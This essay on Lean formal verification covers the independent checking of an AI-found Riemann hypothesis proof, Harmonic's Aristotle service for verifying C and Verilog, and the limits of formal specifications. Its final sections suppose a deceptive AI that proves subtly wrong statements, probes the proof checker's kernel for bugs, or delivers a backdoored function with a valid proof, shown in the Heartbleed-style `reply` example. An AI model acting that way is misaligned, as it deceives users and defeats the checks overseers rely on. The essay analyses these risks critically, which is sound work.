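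Lean's guarantee assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, though Lean needs a little more than the standard version. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper in which Werner translates a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory plus a hierarchy of very large sets.

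Lean's official kernel checked the proof that comes with the checker con-leche, so anyone relying on that proof also relies on the kernel having checked it correctly. The compiler used to build con-leche could also be faulty. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would affect both programs only if Rust's compiler had a matching fault.

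### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis put all of this to use. He released 17 million lines of Lean on November 20, 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. They applied four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

1. Is the formal statement correct?
2. Does the code compile?
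3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

For the first test, the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the function has well-known zeros. Mathlib writes these numbers as −2(n + 1) because Lean's n starts at 0, which is also what made the Fermat statement wrong. It also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one.

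The second test can be hard to run. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled. Compiling alone isn't enough, because Lean also compiles unfinished files. Lau's grasshopper file compiled with four proved lemmas and a `sorry` in place of the main theorem's proof.

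The third test checks that familiar names have their usual meanings, because AI-written code could define its own `RiemannHypothesis`. The community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

For the fourth test, the checkers read an export, a plain record of the definitions and proofs. A Lean file can run other code while it compiles, so using the export protected the proof from any malicious code. Checking with separate programs also mattered because Alpöge had used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions that could display false checkmarks.

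Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on the evening of the release:

| Check | Fault it could catch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Missing or broken code | All 175,187 modules compiled |
| `#print axioms` | A `sorry` or an extra axiom | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Comparison with official Mathlib files | Altered definitions | Every file identical |
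| Kernel replay, which runs each module through the kernel again | A theorem that had bypassed the kernel | No rejections |
| nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | A bug in the official kernel | All three accepted |
| Statement matching | A different theorem under the same name | All five main theorems matched |

Con-leche checked the whole export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. However, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer con-leche accepted it that evening, and con-ron had accepted it by the time of the certification.

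Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Breitner built con-leche with it, and Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude's role would be a serious weakness if the result depended on trusting it, but Bailey's nanoda also accepted the proof, as did checkers that other people had contributed in several programming languages. The people who compiled the library also all obtained the same export file.

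This is good evidence for the central part of Achim's argument. Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude, or read 17 million lines. Mathematicians relied on the experts who had vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, on several checkers not sharing a fault, and on the people with computers large enough to run them. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for this proof, so most readers have to rely on someone else's report of the result, although many strangers could expose a false report.

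The Riemann hypothesis was also a favorable case, because its statement is short and people had checked it before the proof existed. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to state. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of it. According to Buzzard, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. He says he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

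Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If one definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Somebody therefore still has to read those 5,600 lines.

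## Extending the argument to software and to trust in AI systems

De Moura designed Lean to verify software, and mathematicians adopted it later. Achim wants to use it for both mathematics and software. In 2024 he told Sequoia Capital that he hoped engineers could one day confirm by computer that their programs are correct. In August 2026 he predicted that exploits and crashes would be gone in five years.

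### Programs as theorems

Programmers mostly rely on tests, running a program on some inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that engineers already reason more generally as they write code. They work out that if an input lies in a certain range, the output must have a certain property after passing through the program's loops and conditions. He considers this mathematical reasoning, and therefore something Lean can check.

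For example, a function that removes the minus sign from a 32-bit whole number should never return a negative result. This holds for every one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs except −2,147,483,648, because the largest positive number that fits is 2,147,483,647. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of trying that input. A proof must cover every input, so nobody can prove the result is never negative until the programmer fixes the function or rules that input out.

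A specification is a precise statement of what a program or chip must do. It usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. The theorem is that every input meeting the precondition gives an output meeting the postcondition. If the precondition excludes −2,147,483,648, the theorem can be proved, but the proof does not protect a user who enters that number.

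Achim said that some of Aristotle's users were already asking questions of this kind. People writing cryptography wanted to know whether two inputs could ever give the same output, and others writing an autopilot controller wanted to know whether any sequence of inputs could make it unstable. A test might find such a case, but there are too many possible inputs for any practical amount of testing to rule one out.

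### Aristotle for C and Verilog

Harmonic began selling this as a service on October 27, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026). C is the language of much operating-system and device software, and engineers use Verilog to describe chips. Harmonic's product page sets out how the service works:

1. A compiler translates the code into Lean, along with any assertions the programmer has put in it. The compiler uses no AI and always translates the same code the same way. For C it uses separation logic, a method of keeping track of which parts of memory each piece of code can touch.
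2. The user can describe further properties in plain English, and an AI writes them as Lean theorems. Aristotle also suggests properties of its own, EconoTimes reports.
3. Aristotle searches for a proof of each property and tries another approach whenever Lean rejects a step.
4. Each property comes back as proved, refuted or unresolved. A proof comes with the assumptions it rests on, and a refutation comes with an input that the user can run to see the failure.

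Harmonic promises that a result never depends on the AI being right. That is true of the third step but not the second, where an AI turns English into a theorem. If the AI gets the meaning wrong, Lean will check the wrong property. Users also have to trust the compiler in the first step, since a program that always gives the same translation can still be wrong.

### The reported results

| Case | Reported result | Who reports it |
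|---|---|---|
| Tensordyne, Verilog | Bugs 110,000 clock cycles deep in the company's hardest block | Harmonic, with a testimonial from the customer |
| LibTomMath, C | Code 31–38% faster, proved against the same specification | Harmonic |
| DIII-D, existing Verilog | Several rare errors in a system already in use | Users at General Atomics |
| DIII-D, new code | C code and matching Verilog in four hours | Users at General Atomics |

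All four results come from Harmonic or its users. Tensordyne's result is impressive if it holds up, because a chip bug that appears only after 110,000 clock cycles depends on a long sequence of inputs that ordinary tests rarely reproduce. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at the company, says his colleagues can now verify designs with more possible states than traditional tools could handle.

LibTomMath is a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, which cryptography needs. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* adds that Aristotle fixed bugs in the library and proved the faster version equivalent to the original, but this is a summary of Harmonic's announcement. Harrison's *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (2024) described earlier verified code of this kind, an Amazon library of hand-written large-number arithmetic in which every function already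 had a proof.

EconoTimes describes a workshop abstract in which researchers say Aristotle found rare errors in the Verilog of a plasma diagnostic for DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. They say finding the errors by hand could have taken days. In a separate exercise, they gave Aristotle a research paper and a 254-word prompt. It recreated a calculation in C, wrote a Verilog version for a reprogrammable chip, and proved that the two agree bit for bit.

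This proof rules out any difference between the C and the Verilog, but both could contain the same misreading of the paper. To detect that, someone would have to compare the new code with the paper or with the facility's original software.

Harmonic's results on VERINA, a public benchmark from UC Berkeley and Meta, are more direct evidence about specifications. *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle resolved 96.8% of 189 items, each pairing a program with a specification. Aristotle proved that the program matched its specification in 160 items and didn't in 23, or about one in eight.

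One of the 23 was a function that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample was the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, and the specification requires tied numbers to be returned in the order they first appear, which the function didn't do. Harmonic describes the case once as a bug in the algorithm and once as a badly stated specification. Aristotle showed only that the function and the specification don't match, so a person has to decide which one to change.

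The refutation also ends with `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts its answer as an extra axiom, so the refutation relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. That matters little here, because anyone can check the result by running the function on five numbers, but a proof that covers every input cannot be checked this way.

### Heartbleed

Harmonic illustrates the service with Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of the world's web servers. A client could send a server a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was still open. The client also stated the message's length, which the server did not check. If a client sent one byte but gave the length as 64,000, the server returned that byte followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

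The property on Harmonic's page is "The response is never longer than the request." It would have exposed the bug. But a program can satisfy it and leak just as badly:

```
def reply (request secrets : List UInt8) : List UInt8 :=
  secrets.take request.length

theorem reply_not_longer (request secrets : List UInt8) :
    (reply request secrets).length ≤ request.length :=
  List.length_take_le request.length secrets
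```

The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but this function ignores everything about the request except its length and returns that many bytes of the server's secrets. An attacker who sends 1,000 bytes can get 1,000 bytes of secrets back.

Harmonic also offers to prove that C code has no undefined behavior, meaning operations whose result the C standard doesn't define, such as reading past the end of an array. That check would probably have caught Heartbleed too, but it wouldn't catch a C version of `reply` that copies from the wrong place in memory it is allowed to read.

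A better specification is that the response must repeat the request's message exactly. It is just as short, and `reply` fails it. An engineer who knows what the feature is for would easily think of it, but one who has just read about Heartbleed might write the weaker property because that bug involved an incorrect length.

### Who writes the specification

Tenev expects engineers to spend less time reviewing code and more time, as he told Sequoia Capital, "collaborating on specs". This works best where the specification is much shorter than the program. Sorting a list is easy to specify. But Tenev also talks about an AI-generated web browser of about one and a half million lines, and nobody has a short specification of everything a browser should do.

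One way around this is to use an existing program as the specification, as Harmonic did with LibTomMath. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* does something similar for translations from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. Its software reads the original and generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy, so nobody has to write it by hand. AI models then produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. The drawback is that a correct translation also reproduces any errors in the original.

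AI can also write the specification from scratch. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a GitHub workflow in which AI agents study a codebase, decide what it should do, and prove theorems about it with almost no human help. On three codebases, the workflow produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence that the workflow is useful than the number of theorems, since a theorem can be true but trivial. An AI that infers a program's purpose from its code may also mistake a bug for intended behavior and prove that the program always behaves that way.

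### What lies below and around the program

A proof about C code assumes that the C compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions, preserves whatever the proof was about. This can fail even when the compiler has no bug. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker may be able to recover the key from differences in timing. Bernstein's *Fast, constant-time, correct* (2025) describes a 2021 change to the compiler GCC that often broke this protection. The compiler recognized a piece of arithmetic as a yes-or-no test and compiled it as one. The outputs stayed the same, so a proof about outputs would still have held. Bernstein also cites a 2024 demonstration that extracted secret keys from the reference software for the encryption scheme Kyber.

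Amazon worked around part of the problem when it built Cedar, its access-control language. According to Fonseca, the developers proved theorems about a reference version in Lean but ran a separate version in Rust, and they used tests to check that the two agreed. They considered running the Lean version directly but decided against it, partly because a bug in Lean's compiler could have created a security hole.

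Fonseca says that verification used to cover only a small core of a program or a simplified model of it, and that several groups now aim to verify the whole stack. Theorem and Anthropic have worked on open-source software running on a particular type of processor, and AutoResearch says it has verified seven tools down to their calls to the operating system. Verifying each layer removes an assumption about the layer below. The bottom layer is a physical chip, which can overheat or have a manufacturing defect.

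Proofs about software also rely on assumptions about its surroundings. A proof that an autopilot is stable depends on a model of how the aircraft responds and on accurate sensor readings. A verified login page will still admit a thief who has the right password.

Partial proofs are still useful. In discussing a Lean proof about the core of a cryptographic virtual machine, the Ethereum Foundation argues that even a weaker theorem with extra assumptions helps security experts focus on what verification didn't cover.

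Achim's forecast is therefore too strong as stated. AI has made proofs far easier to produce, and they could eliminate whole classes of bug from code that people choose to verify, but some crashes come from hardware and some exploits use behavior that the specification allows. Old code also makes a five-year deadline harder to meet. KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions that researchers had recently used AI to find critical bugs in PHP, the language behind many websites, which set off a global rush to install patches. Someone would have to verify or replace software like this by 2031. In 2024, Tenev predicted more cautiously that most *newly written* software would be verified within five to ten years. Achim was also more modest at the October launch, where he called mathematical verification "a new way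 to identify defects and vulnerabilities".

### Where the method stops

Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that a system like Aristotle is limited to problems where people can agree on what counts as a valid sequence of reasoning steps. These include mathematics, chess and software. He doubts that they include history essays, though he allowed that there might be some objective way to value them.

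Tenev is more hopeful. He said Aristotle might one day turn current events from the internet into axioms and check facts against them. He also recalled that the first version would build a theory for the sentence "all is love" and return a correct proof that it was probably true. The proof may well have been valid, but it rested on Aristotle's own definition of "love". Conclusions drawn from the news would have the same weakness, because Lean would accept a false report as readily as a true one, so Achim's boundary is the better guide.

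Lean can check the mathematics of a physical theory, but not whether the theory describes the universe. Achim expects AI to produce "theoretical explanations for everything, basically" by 2030, perhaps including five different theories that unify quantum mechanics with general relativity. He said that "AI is not omniscient" and that physicists would then have to build colliders and run experiments to find out which one is right.

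### Trusting the output and trusting the system

Labenz asked whether Harmonic had tried to interpret what happens inside its models. Achim replied that people often use interpretability as a proxy for trustworthiness, because they want to make sure a system does the right thing and follows the user's intent. Harmonic hadn't needed it, he said, because "we've solved the trustworthiness question upfront by focusing on formally verified output".

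Achim's argument is nearly right for a system that only writes proofs. A deceptive Aristotle could prove something subtly different from what its users asked, or look for a bug in Lean's kernel. But anyone who reads the formal statement and runs independent checkers can use the proof without having to trust Aristotle.

Software gives a deceptive AI more opportunities to mislead its user. The AI could deliberately write `reply`, prove that the response is never longer than the request, and deliver a program with a back door and a valid certificate. A strong enough specification would prevent this, but the user would have to anticipate the trick.

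The gap widens when an AI acts on its own. An agent that manages someone's email decides which messages to answer, what to leave out and whom to tell. Usually no one can state formally what makes such a decision good, so Lean has nothing to check. A proof certifies one output, but it doesn't show what the system is trying to achieve or what it will do later with different information, which interpretability researchers hope to find out.

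When Labenz asked whether the founders worried about safety, Tenev said "the outputs of our system are constrained". Aristotle produced Lean files and couldn't send requests to anyone's Gmail account. This answer doesn't depend on proof. Tenev expected the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, caused by models that run on their own and interact with other systems. He said Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected its model to the outside world.

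This is a good reason for limited concern about Aristotle as it was in February 2026, but it is less reassuring about a service that writes C and Verilog, because people run that code on real machines. Tenev also hopes that Aristotle will eventually power a spacecraft, like a benevolent version of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Achim said that "a safe HAL 9000 sounds great". In the film, HAL kills most of the crew because they threaten its mission. A plan to do that would pass Lean's check as long as each step followed from the one before.

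Christian Szegedy, then chief scientist at Morph Labs, makes a similar case to Achim's. According to the summary of TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasts the informal reasoning of language models, which is prone to "errors and subversion", with provably correct formal reasoning, which he considers a robust path toward AI safety. Like Achim, he also values formal mathematics as a source of reliable training data. His concern about subversion adds to the argument, since a proof checker rejects deliberate false steps as well as accidental ones.

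The main difficulty for both men is that a proof of safety needs a formal definition of safety. "The program never reads outside this block of memory" is easy to formalize, but formalizing "The assistant never manipulates its user" would require a mathematical definition of manipulation and a model of how people react to what they read. Without these, nobody can state the theorem, however good AI becomes at proving things.

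A defender of formal methods can reply that people don't need to prove anything about an AI's intentions if they can prove that it can't get out of the environment it runs in. Fonseca reports that Theorem has proved isolation properties of a sandbox (a closed environment for running AI agents) built on xv6, a small academic operating system. This turns Tenev's constraint into something Lean could check. If the proof covers everything that matters and the hardware works, an agent inside can't reach files or networks outside its permissions, whatever its intentions. But most people want agents that can send messages, spend money and change code. Once they grant those permissions, the sandbox allows harmful emails as well as helpful ones.
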